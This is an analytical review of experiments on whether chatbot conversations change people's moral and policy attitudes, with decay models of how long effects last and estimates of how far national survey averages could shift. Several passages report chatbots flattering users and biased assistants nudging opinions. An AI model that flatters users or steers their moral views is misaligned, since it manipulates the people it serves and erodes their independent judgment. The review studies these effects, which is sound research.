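The flattery also did not seem to make people more self-righteous in general. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01) or on how favourably people rated themselves against the average person (*d* = 0.06). Flattered participants reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. None of these outcomes is a moral attitude towards an act or practice. The conversations ranged over 16 possible topics, so the experiment was not designed to push one opinion repeatedly.

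*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured something close to a moral attitude. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another knew the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

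People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.6 points in total from first to last, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness grow faster. The researchers fitted a straight line through the five days, so their estimates cannot show whether either increase was slowing.

Before the first session and after the last, participants also rated whether it is acceptable for people to turn to chatbots for various purposes. Acceptance rose by 0.17 points for asking advice, 0.45 for care, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. Some participants may have based these ratings more on social convention or safety than on morality. Because acceptance was measured only twice, the data can't show whether it changed on the first day or gradually over the week.

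It is also uncertain how much of the change the conversations caused, because everyone in the study used a chatbot and there was no comparison group that didn't. After a week of being paid to confide in an AI, some people may have called the practice acceptable because it had become familiar, and others because they wanted to justify what they had just done. The randomised comparison is more reliable, but it only compares versions of the chatbot with each other. Both personalised versions left people slightly less accepting of asking chatbots for advice than the version without personal information did (*d* = −0.23 and −0.16). The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

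They also gave everyone a questionnaire about moral values at the start, with items such as whether compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue, but they report no second round. Repeating it after the fifth session would have shown whether the three versions affected those values differently, although a week of relationship advice is unlikely to change them much.

Both of these studies changed the subject from session to session, but *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) kept it the same. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large) about one subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the user's first message, keep replies short and never let the user change the subject. They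 did not tell the models to persuade users of a position.

After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how firmly they held to their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a relevant charity. Carrillo and colleagues present the study as a dataset for research on persuasion over time, not as a test of whether influence accumulates. The schedule suits that question, but the measures are less suitable. Self-reported change is unreliable, as the trolley experiments showed, and a rating of how much an opinion changed does not record the direction, so four changes of equal size could add up or cancel out.

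The dataset includes no group that skipped the conversations. Only 770 of 2,644 registered users met all the inclusion criteria, such as completing four conversations, so people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot are probably overrepresented. None of the ratings measured whether participants thought anything was right or wrong, and the imaginary donation measures moral attitudes no better than the gifts to Save the Children did.

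The total effect in Kalla's eight-week field experiment was tiny, which is a reason to doubt that weak influences always grow large when repeated. But the result does not show whether later exposures added less than the first ones or whether every exposure had almost no effect.

### How to test whether moral influence adds up

None of these multi-session studies asked people the same moral question about a public issue before and after a series of conversations on that issue. A suitable experiment would give everyone eight weekly sessions with a chatbot, so that all participants became equally used to it. The groups would differ in how many sessions dealt with the moral issue, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms. One group would discuss it every week, another only in the first week, another only in the last, and an active control group never. The other sessions would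 cover unrelated topics. The researchers would randomly assign each participant a chatbot that argued either that the practice is wrong or that it is acceptable, so that regression to the mean would not be mistaken for influence.

The most informative comparison would be between people who discussed the issue every week and people who discussed it only in the last week. Both groups would have just had the same kind of conversation, so a larger shift in the first group would mean that the earlier conversations had added something. Follow-ups after one, three and six months would show whether repetition also makes the shift fade more slowly. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for first ratings, the experiment would need about 700 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 points.

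Rating an issue repeatedly could itself make people stick to their earlier answers, so half the participants should rate it only at the start, after the last session and at the follow-ups. The others would also rate it just before each weekly session, which would show how much of the previous week's change remained. To cover ordinary use, the researchers could run a second version in which nobody argues and participants write about food or farming each week with an assistant whose suggestions lean one way.

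Such an experiment would also have to address its effects on participants. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling participants about the bias afterwards did not undo its effect, so a debriefing alone might leave people with opinions the researchers had given them. A final conversation presenting the other side's best arguments might work better, as it did for people a chatbot had persuaded of false conspiracy theories. It would have to come after the last follow-up, because it would erase the effect the follow-ups are meant to measure.

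## What the experiments agree on and where they differ

In nearly all of these experiments, people's answers moved right after the conversation or advice, usually by 6 to 17 per cent of the scale. The results differ much more on how long the change lasts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of the shift in verdicts on moral dilemmas remained after two weeks. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months. But less than half of the effect on policy attitudes remained after one month, and in a later study only about a seventh remained after five to ten months.

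In the table, figures marked "opposite" are gaps between people whom the researchers pushed in opposite directions, so about half of each gap is comparable with the other figures.

| Study | What people judged | People | Immediate shift (% of scale) | Cohen's *d* | Follow-up | Retention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Pushing a stranger off a bridge | 767, across two dilemmas | 38% of respondents, opposite | – | None | – | Excluded 59% of participants after assignment |
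| Landes and colleagues, first study | Selfish or considerate choices | 189 | 13–15, opposite | – | None | – | One fixed message |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | 20 moral dilemmas | 124 | No fixed range | 0.90 and 0.98, opposite | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% | Retested only dilemmas people had discussed |
| Teng and colleagues | Mild everyday wrongs | 53 | 6 (lenient), 16 (strict) | 0.61 and 0.79, recalculated | 2 weeks | Unclear | Regression to the mean |
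| Cheng and colleagues | Own conduct in a real conflict | 800 | 17, opposite | About 0.6 | None | – | Comparison chatbot criticised everyone |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Standardised testing | 1,485 | Up to 12 | – | None | – | Deliberately biased tool |
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Own conspiracy theory | 774 (748 after correction) | 17 | 1.15 | 2 months | About 88% | Figures predate the correction |
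| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1,224 | 13 | 0.64 | 5 weeks | 49% | Method can find persistence without influence |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | British policies | About 19,000 at follow-up | 9 | – | 1 month | 36% and 42% | A third missed the follow-up |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Ten British policies | 2,782 at follow-up | 13 | – | 5–10 months | 14% | Follow-up not preregistered |

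### Why some effects look so large

The values of *d* exaggerate the contrast between studies. The conspiracy experiment has a *d* of 1.15 partly because it included only believers, whose answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same shift would give a *d* of 0.67, and a 9-point shift in policy attitudes would give 0.36. The conspiracy effect would then be about twice as large as the policy effect, rather than three times as large.

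Participants in the dilemma experiment also conversed far more, having about 49 exchanges with a chatbot, compared with an average of seven turns in the British policy studies. In the second study, which included people who used no chatbot, the intended effects were smaller but still large, at 0.77 and 0.67.

Small samples may explain some of the rest. With 124 people, Lyu and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between their groups only if it was at least 0.45. The Hong Kong researchers planned their sample of 53 around large effects. Studies this small rarely find a significant result unless the estimate is large, so if researchers don't publish their unsuccessful attempts, the published effects will be too big on average. But this can hardly explain the whole dilemma result, because the 95 per cent interval around the *d* of 0.90 starts at about 0.5 and the second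 study found the effect again in different people.

Selective publication could make effects seem to fade faster or more slowly than they do. An immediate effect that chance has inflated tends to be smaller at follow-up, which exaggerates the fading. But a small study that finds a lasting effect is more likely to attract interest than one that finds a brief effect, which exaggerates how long effects last. Only two small studies of moral judgment had a follow-up, too few to tell which distortion is stronger.

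### How fast the effects fade

The two retention figures from the British policy studies, 36 and 42 per cent, have a midpoint of 39 per cent. Suppose an effect loses the same share of what remains in every month, which is exponential decay. Retention after *t* days is then

*R*(*t*) = 0.39^(*t*/30),

and the half-life, the time in which half the effect disappears, is

30 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.39) ≈ 22 days.

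At that rate, 0.9 per cent of an effect would remain after five months and 0.008 per cent after ten. The study comparing AI with expert persuaders started from an effect of 12.9 points, so about 0.1 points should have remained after five months and almost none after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points remained, or 14 per cent of the initial effect, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The prediction would fall below that interval even if everyone had answered after only five months.

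Decay that slows down over time fits better. One possibility is that most of the effect fades quickly and leaves a residue:

*R*(*t*) = 0.14 + 0.86 × 2^(−*t*/17).

Another is that the effect never stops fading but does so ever more slowly:

*R*(*t*) = (1 + *t*/5)^(−0.48).

The constants in both curves were chosen to give 39 per cent at one month and 14 per cent at ten months. At other times, their predictions differ.

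| Time since the conversation | Constant rate | Fading to a residue | Fading ever more slowly | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 64% | 63% | 53% | 59% and 74% (dilemmas) |
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% | 36% and 42% (policies) |
| 2 months | 15% | 21% | 29% | About 88% (conspiracy beliefs) |
| 3 months | 6% | 16% | 24% | – |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% | 14% | 14% (policies) |
| 2 years | 0% | 14% | 9% | – |

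One would expect a slower tail if the immediate effect mixes politeness that soon wears off with a few lasting changes of mind. If the effect decayed at a constant rate, it would not show up in a survey a year later, whereas a lasting residue would. A follow-up after three months could help distinguish the two slower curves, but for an effect of 12.9 points their predictions differ by only about one point, so it would need a very large sample.

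It is uncertain whether the fading slows over time, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments. The ten-month experiment used newer models and policies that debaters had chosen, and many of its participants had several conversations. Its effects may have faded at a constant rate that was slower than in the earlier studies, in which case 82 per cent would have remained after one month, about twice as much as in those studies. That seems unlikely, but nobody measured the effects at one month in that experiment.

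### What could explain the differences in retention

In the two-week row, the dilemma effects kept 59 and 74 per cent of their size, while effects on policy attitudes would probably have kept 53 to 64 per cent. With only about 60 people in each group, that is no clear difference. The high retention in the dilemma study may therefore mainly reflect how early the researchers asked again. The effect on conspiracy beliefs is the exception. Even on the strictest assumption about dropouts, about three-quarters of it remained after two months, far more than any of the curves predicts.

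Retesting people on the items they had discussed is a serious weakness of the dilemma study, but it doesn't obviously explain why retention differed, because the conspiracy and policy researchers did the same. The retesting could matter more for dilemmas if people remember accepting or rejecting a vivid sacrifice more easily than giving a pensions proposal 63 out of 100. Lyu and colleagues followed earlier persuasion research in choosing a two-week interval, partly to reduce the influence of memory, but did not test whether that was long enough.

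People's views are probably easier to shift on unfamiliar questions. The people who helped select the Hong Kong cases were unsure of their judgments, and chatbots moved voters less in the American election than in the Canadian one. In the study of expert persuaders, AI outperformed humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. But unfamiliarity does not explain well why shifts last, because someone without a firm view should also be easy to move back. And the most durable change was among participants who had named a conspiracy theory they already believed.

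The experiments do not consistently show that new evidence has a more lasting effect than new emphasis. Evidence might be expected to last longer, since someone who learns that burning jet fuel can weaken steel may keep that knowledge, while someone reminded of a policy's drawbacks may soon think about its benefits again. But in the study of expert persuaders, AI supplied about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and most of the effect still disappeared. The dilemma chatbots could not add facts to the cases, yet their influence lasted at least two weeks.

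A narrower version of the explanation fits better. The conspiracy chatbot argued against the particular reasons for a person's belief, and everyday news may be less likely to restore those reasons than to revive old views on taxes or immigration. People may also retain little from a rapid stream of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so feeling informed is weak evidence of what people learned.

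The results on antisemitic conspiracy theories complicate this account, since an estimated 49 per cent of the change remained after five weeks. People may find these theories harder to give up for good because they encounter them again, or because disliking Jews gives them a reason to return to them. Both explanations are speculative, and to test them researchers would have to randomly vary what people hear after the conversation.

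### How long people influence each other

The Hong Kong researchers contrast their result with the three-day limit reported in *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014). Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 photographed faces on an eight-point scale and after each rating saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 other students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. The group's opinion still influenced ratings after three days, but not after seven.

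Huang, Kendrick and Yu infer that the students had privately changed their views for a short time, since mere public compliance should have ended sooner. But their experiment is a poor baseline for a conversation about right and wrong. The students saw only a number for each of several hundred faces, with no reasons given, and they probably remembered few of the numbers a week later.

Conversations between people can have effects that last longer. In deep canvassing, canvassers visit voters at home and encourage them to see an issue from another person's perspective. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether such conversations, lasting about ten minutes, reduced prejudice against transgender people in South Florida. According to The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016), 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters. The comparison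 group talked with a canvasser about recycling, which served as an active control. Three months later, the voters who had discussed transgender people were still less prejudiced than the comparison group.

An earlier study by LaCour and Green reported that canvassers lastingly changed opinions about same-sex marriage, but *Science* retracted it after Broockman and Kalla helped expose it as fraudulent. In a Retraction Watch interview, *Science advances incrementally* (2016), they point out that the retraction left the original hypothesis unproven but did not refute it. Their own experiment is much better evidence that one conversation can affect an attitude close to a moral one for months.

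Human influence does not always last that long. The people who competed against AI had no detectable effect left at the follow-up (0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9). That study is the fairest comparison available because humans and AI argued about the same policies in the same format, and it did not establish whether AI's influence lasts longer. The gap between three days and three months is therefore more likely to depend on the kind of influence than on whether it comes from a person or a machine.

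The effects of deep canvassing may last because people reach the conclusion partly through their own memories rather than through facts they soon forget. The chatbot experiments have not really tested this. In the British policy studies, deep canvassing made the chatbots less persuasive, and in the later study, human persuaders who relied mostly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But both results concern opinions right after the conversation, and an approach with a smaller immediate effect could still have a larger effect after three months.

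### How much moral answers change without any influence

People's judgments of particular cases can change within a week, though the Hong Kong paper describes moral beliefs as deeply ingrained and stable over time. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same six sacrificial dilemmas a week apart, 14 per cent of the answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, from approving of the sacrifice to rejecting it or the reverse. The share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma.

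Many of the people who changed their ratings seem to have wavered or used the scale inconsistently, and few seem to have changed their minds. People who had changed a rating between the first and second rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again between the second and third. If they had found a good reason for the first change, we would expect them to have kept the new rating.

People also answer inconsistently when they choose between patients. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case.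 At 20 per cent, two answers from the same person to the same question would differ up to about a third of the time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design with up to ten sessions.

Answers were most consistent when nearly every characteristic favoured the same patient, and least consistent when the characteristics were more evenly balanced. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Some people came to rely on fewer characteristics over time, which may be a real change in how they decided. Others varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention.

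General moral statements, which are closer to survey questions, do not seem much more stable than judgments about dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with items from two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of the better known questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Scores on two occasions correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and at 0.46 to 0.75 in the other.

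Such wavering makes it hard to tell whose minds a chatbot changed, even in a randomised experiment. If 14 per cent of answers cross the midpoint in an ordinary week, a participant who switches sides after talking to a chatbot may well have switched anyway. Averages are much steadier than individual answers because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a small shift in one direction can be detected in the average even when it can't be detected in any one person.

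### Whether moral convictions resist

A moral conviction is an attitude that someone regards as a matter of fundamental right and wrong, not just preference or convention. People can answer a moral question without having a conviction about it. Someone may rate the manager's favouritism 7 out of 9 without caring much about it, while another person's opposition to abortion may be central to her life.

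Reviewing earlier research, Lyu and colleagues write that people often strongly resist attempts to change their moral principles. People may suspect a hidden agenda and take the argument as an attack. Reasoning without emotional force also often fails to change moral positions, and the studies Lyu and colleagues cite include *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley and colleagues, 2018). Chatbots might meet less resistance because they seem to have no motives of their own, or more because they seem to have no feelings.

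The dilemma experiment showed that chatbots can change people's moral judgments, but it included no human persuader, so it cannot show whether the chatbots were more persuasive because they seemed to have no motives. The trolley and conspiracy experiments suggest that this matters little, since AI also influenced people who thought a human had written its words.

Social expectations may help keep moral convictions stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which people saw moral stances as more binding than practical ones, and judged leaders hypocritical for abandoning a moral stance. The same pressure could preserve a new view. Someone who has told her friends she now thinks eating meat is wrong may be reluctant to take it back, even if a chatbot first persuaded her. Participants in an online study who only moved a slider made no such commitment.

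No chatbot experiment seems to have measured moral conviction beforehand and then compared how far strong and weak convictions moved. The nearest evidence is that the conspiracy effect was only about a third to a half of the average among people who called their theory extremely important. Importance is not the same as moral conviction, but this is a reason not to apply the average shifts in the table to people's deepest moral commitments. Lyu and colleagues have published their data, and if the files include the answers to each dilemma, other researchers could check whether verdicts moved less on cases that many people feel strongly about.

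## Could such effects move a national average?

Within a year, conversations with AI probably move the national average on a moral question by less than a point on a 0–100 scale, too little for existing surveys to detect. Over five or ten years the influence could be much larger. That depends mainly on whether most conversations push people in the same direction and whether each leaves a small permanent effect that adds up with repetition, and researchers have hardly measured either.

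### How much the averages move anyway

Acceptance of homosexuality is a good test case because several surveys have tracked it for decades. Gallup (2026) has asked American adults every May since 2001 whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable or morally wrong. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1973 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. In the World Values Survey, people in many countries rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), which reports the British results, counts ratings of 8 to 10 as "justifiable".

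| Survey | Answer counted | First figure | Latest figure | Average change per year, in percentage points | Sampling error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States | Morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 62% (2026) | +0.9 | ±5 |
| General Social Survey, United States | Not wrong at all | 11% (1973) | 63% (2022) | +1.1 | about ±2 |
| World Values Survey, Britain (King's College London) | Justifiable | 12% (1981) | 66% (2022) | +1.3 | about ±2 |

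The 63 per cent figure comes from an analysis by Ryan Burge, as described by Baptist News Global. Unweighted counts for the General Social Survey's *homosex* variable give 61 per cent. The last two sampling errors are simple calculations from the number of respondents, so the true errors are somewhat larger.

The trend in American opinion has recently reversed. Gallup's figure rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year until it reached 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent in 2023 and 62 per cent in 2026. The General Social Survey shows a similar but weaker reversal. Downey's *Sexual morality* finds that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 percentage points in the thirty years after 1990 and has risen a little since 2020.

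Single yearly changes in Gallup's figure mean little, and the trend over many years is a much better guide to opinion. From one May to the next, the figure has moved up or down by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Gallup now asks about 750 people, which gives a margin of error of ±5 points. If every poll had that margin, chance alone would produce an average change of about 2.9 points. The margin of error for a change between two such polls is about ±7 points.

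Larger moves do occur. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of its 20 behaviours, including birth control and gambling, fell by 6 to 9 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. Each question went to about three-quarters of the same 1,001 people, so one unusually strict sample could have lowered several figures together. Five falls of that size would be surprising if the questions had gone to separate samples.

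The largest yearly change in the series on same-sex relations was the drop of 7 percentage points between May 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, but chatbots are very unlikely to have caused the drop. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 per cent of American adults now use ChatGPT, more than double the share in 2023, so fewer than 22 per cent had used it by then. To cause the drop, ChatGPT would have had to turn about a third of those users against same-sex relations within months. Gallup attributes the changes that year largely to Republicans, who increasingly call themselves conservative on social issues.

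A sudden change in a moral average is not, by itself, evidence of AI influence. In Britain, the share of people who consider casual sex justifiable rose from 27 to 42 per cent between 2018 and 2022, and the interviews ended nearly three months before ChatGPT appeared.

How a survey asks a question also affects the average more than most plausible AI effects would. In 2017, Gallup found that 63 per cent of Americans accepted gay or lesbian relations, while only 44 per cent of Americans in the World Values Survey rated homosexuality 8 or higher. The General Social Survey interviewed most people face to face until the pandemic, mainly used the web in 2021, and combined face-to-face, telephone and web interviews in 2022 and 2024. If people answer a moral question more frankly without an interviewer present, such changes in method can move the average by a point or two even though nobody has changed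 their mind.

### A model of repeated small pushes

Suppose that people sometimes discuss one particular moral question with a chatbot. Let *m* be the immediate effect of a conversation, in points on a 0–100 scale, *p* the share of adults who have such a conversation in a given month, *b* the net direction of the conversations, and *r* the share of an effect that remains after a month. Then

next month's shift = *r* × this month's shift + *p* × *b* × *m*.

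Each month, part of the existing shift fades and new conversations add to it. The shift stops growing when the two amounts are equal, at

long-run shift = *p* × *b* × *m* / (1 − *r*).

This estimate uses *m* = 10, close to the effects in the British policy studies, and *r* = 0.39, the midpoint of their one-month retention figures. If a tenth of adults have such a conversation every month and every conversation pushes the same way (*b* = 1), the long-run shift is 0.1 × 1 × 10 / 0.61, or 1.6 points. The average makes most of that shift within three months, then levels off even if the conversations continue. If 60 per cent of the conversations push one way and 40 per cent the other (*b* = 0.2), the long-run shift is 0.3 points.

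The shift is 1.6 points right after each month's conversations and falls to 0.6 points before the next ones. Because people talk with chatbots on different days throughout the month, a pollster would find a shift of about 1.1 points.

Polls usually report the share of people who hold a view, so a shift in the average score has to be converted into a change in that share. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points and an average near the midpoint of the scale, each point near the midpoint contains about 1.3 per cent of people. A shift of 1.6 points would then move about 2 per cent of people across the midpoint. Where 83 per cent already accept something, as with birth control, fewer people are close to the midpoint and about 1.4 per cent would cross it.

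If effects fade at a constant rate, almost nothing is left after ten months, but about 14 per cent of AI's effect on policy attitudes remained in the study of expert persuaders. If that 14 per cent never fades and effects add up, each month's conversations permanently shift the average by 0.14 points, or 1.7 points a year, on top of a temporary shift of about 1.2 points. Even if no part of the effect is permanent, the average could still creep up if effects fade more and more slowly. The table applies the fading curves from the previous section, with *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 10.

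| How effects fade | Shift after 1 year, *b* = 1 | Shift after 5 years, *b* = 1 | Shift after 1 year, *b* = 0.2 | Shift after 5 years, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| To a residue of 14% | 2.9 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Ever more slowly | 3.2 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the formula, doubling *p*, *b* or *m* doubles the shift, but experiments have narrowed down *m* far more than the rest. A deliberate attempt at persuasion usually moves answers by 6 to 17 points, about a threefold range, while *b* could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A residue matters even more over time because it makes the shift keep growing instead of levelling off. With *b* = 0.2 and a constant rate of fading, a chatbot twice as persuasive would move the average by 0.7 points in total. A chatbot of ordinary persuasiveness would move it by 9.6 points in five years if its conversations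 all pushed the same way and left a residue.

That last figure is almost certainly too high, because the model lets effects add up without limit. If the same tenth of adults discuss the question every month, each of them moves permanently by about 17 points a year. Someone who starts at 50 reaches the top of the scale in about three years, so the national average cannot rise by more than 5 points. It could rise further only if the conversations reached different people.

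No one has even tested whether a person's tenth conversation has as much lasting effect as the first. If only the first has a lasting effect, each person's attitude shifts by at most 1.4 points in the long term, and so does the average. One eight-week experiment on a single moral question would therefore narrow the long-term estimate more than another dozen measurements of the immediate effect.

### How many people discuss moral questions with AI

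Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 24 per cent of American adults used chatbots daily, 25 per cent used them less often and 51 per cent never used them. So *p* cannot be much above a half, and it is probably far lower for any one moral question, because people mostly use chatbots for other things.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 13 per cent of adults get news from chatbots and 10 per cent use them for emotional support. Use for emotional support is 20 per cent among adults under 30 and 2 per cent in the oldest group, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49 per cent of messages as "Asking", which includes requests for advice, and 11 per cent as "Expressing", which includes personal reflection. But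 *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by one of the researchers who analysed ChatGPT's message data, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent of all messages.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to counting moral conversations. Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one for each user. In about 6 per cent of those kept, users asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sorted these into nine domains. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76 per cent. Ethics, law, parenting, spirituality and personal development made up the other 24 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent of all the conversations kept, so the share for ethics alone is smaller still.

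This count leaves out most of the conversations that matter for moral indicators. Anthropic's researchers excluded general requests for opinions, so "Should I tell my sister I'm gay?" would count but "Is homosexuality wrong?" would not. Many conversations labelled as being about relationships or parenting also raise moral questions.

For a question that people seldom raise, *p* = 0.1 is probably too high. Suppose, as a guess, that 0.1 per cent of conversations deal with the morality of same-sex relations and that a typical user has 30 conversations a month. About 3 per cent of users would then discuss the subject in a given month, or 1.5 per cent of all adults. If every chatbot pushed the same way and there was no residue, the long-run shift would be about 0.2 points.

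AI could reach more people through channels other than chatbots. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, according to Gottfried and colleagues. These summaries are short and readers don't argue with them, but in Britain a 200-word persuasive message had about the same effect after a month as a conversation. If summaries on moral questions took sides, they could have more influence than chatbots because they reach more people. But most searches aren't about morality, and a summary that lists several views may not change readers' attitudes.

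The share of people who ask chatbots about an issue also changes with events. In the month before a referendum on assisted dying, perhaps half of all chatbot users, or about a quarter of adults, would ask about it. If every answer leaned the same way and moved people by 10 points, the national average would shift by 2.5 points at first, and 1 point of that would remain a month later. Such a temporary shift could decide a close vote even if surveys a year later showed no trace of it.

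### Whether the pushes cancel

Flattery is one reason the effects might cancel out, since it pushes supporters and opponents of a practice in opposite directions. How often chatbots flatter their users depends on the model and the subject. Using an automated rating, Anthropic found flattery in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In tests on relationship advice, its newer Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as its predecessor.

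If a chatbot agreed with everyone, its effects on the national average would cancel out exactly only if opinion were evenly split. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 62 per cent accepted gay or lesbian relations and 33 per cent considered them wrong, so the share of people pushed towards acceptance would be 29 percentage points larger than the share pushed the other way. Among adults aged 18 to 34, who accept such relations by 81 to 15 per cent, the gap would be 66 points. But the chatbot would only make people surer of the view they already hold. This could slightly raise average acceptance on a 0–100 scale, but it would not change Gallup's figures, which measure only how many people are on each side.

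A chatbot that presents both sides of every question may also shift the average. When 83 per cent of people find birth control acceptable, far more users hear a new argument against their view than a new argument for it. Even-handed answers could therefore pull lopsided averages slightly towards the middle, though none of the experiments tested this.

The opposing argument is that people use only a few chatbots, so the chatbots' influence may not cancel out. ChatGPT reaches 44 per cent of American adults and Google's Gemini about a quarter, while Grok, Claude and Character.ai each reach about a tenth or fewer. Much of the influence of friends, priests and newspapers cancels out because they disagree with one another, but if two models handle most conversations and lean the same way, their influence adds up across millions of users. Companies also copy each other's methods and train on much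 of the same text, which makes shared leanings more likely.

Several models shared leanings on the trolley problem and other dilemmas, but their answers depended on the wording, and answers on the trolley problem are weak evidence of how models lean on abortion or divorce. A model's verdict is also only a rough guide to *b*, because a chatbot that gives a verdict when researchers demand one may decline to in conversation, or may yield to a user who disagrees.

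Researchers could measure the net direction in which chatbots push users' moral views without recruiting participants. For each of Gallup's 20 behaviours, they would simulate conversations with users who start on different sides and have independent raters judge which way each reply pushes. They would need to weight the results by how many people use each chatbot and what they typically say to it. Repeating this for every major release would show whether the models are converging.

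Without such measurements, *b* = 1 is best seen as an upper limit, which a chatbot would approach only if its developer steered it deliberately. An exact balance would also be a coincidence. A value like 0.2 is a plausible guess for many questions, though the sign may differ between questions.

### Outside a paid experiment

Most of the figures for *m* come from people whom researchers paid to sit through a persuasion attempt. Unpaid people can ignore it, as most voters did in the texting campaign that Tadepalli describes, or may take in less of it. In Kalla's field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved political attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is about 1 point if the standard deviation is 30.

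Kalla's result is useful because it already accounts for repetition and fading. If every American who uses a chatbot received the same treatment in the same direction, the national average would move by about half a point. If opposing effects cancelled all but a fifth of that shift (a net direction of 0.2), the average would move by a tenth of a point.

Ordinary users may be more open to influence than the targets of a campaign because they started the conversation. Someone who asks whether she should report a colleague wants an answer, and advice she has asked for may move her more than a message she did not expect. But the people who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool hadn't asked for anyone's opinion, and their views still moved by up to 12 points. In everyday use, *m* could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 points, depending on what people are doing when the influence reaches them.

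The estimates already reflect opposing messages to some extent through *r*, so lowering them further to account for those messages would count the same influence twice. Participants in the follow-ups spent the intervening weeks among their usual news, friends and arguments, which probably caused part of the fading. Retention would change only if those surroundings did. For example, fading might speed up during a campaign against a chatbot's perceived bias, or slow down if a user's friends had all talked to the same chatbot.

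Users could also pass on their changed attitudes to other people. If each one-point change in the average leads people to shift one another by a further *s* points, the total change is 1 + *s* + *s*² + … = 1 / (1 − *s*) times the direct effect. With *s* = 0.2, a direct shift of 1.6 points becomes 2.0. None of the experiments measured *s*. Conversation with others can also pull a user back to her earlier view, so social contact could weaken the effect of chatbots as well as amplify it.

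### Set against the surveys

The fairest comparison is between averages. In the research by Alexander and colleagues, acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce rose by .10 on a scale from 0 to 1 over an average of 17 years, or about 0.6 points a year on a 0–100 scale. A temporary shift of 1.6 points would equal nearly three years of that rise. The scenario with a residue would add 1.7 points a year if *b* = 1, almost three times the historical rate, and 0.3 points a year if *b* = 0.2, about half the historical rate.

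None of the temporary shifts would stand out in existing polls. A change of 2 percentage points is far below the margin of error for comparing two Gallup polls (±7 points) and also below that for two rounds of the General Social Survey (roughly ±3). A pollster would need about 9,200 people in each of two surveys to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, around twelve times Gallup's sample. The World Values Survey has larger samples in some countries but is run only every few years. Chatbot use has grown quickly during its current round, which runs from 2024 to 2026, so countries will have answered at different stages of that growth.

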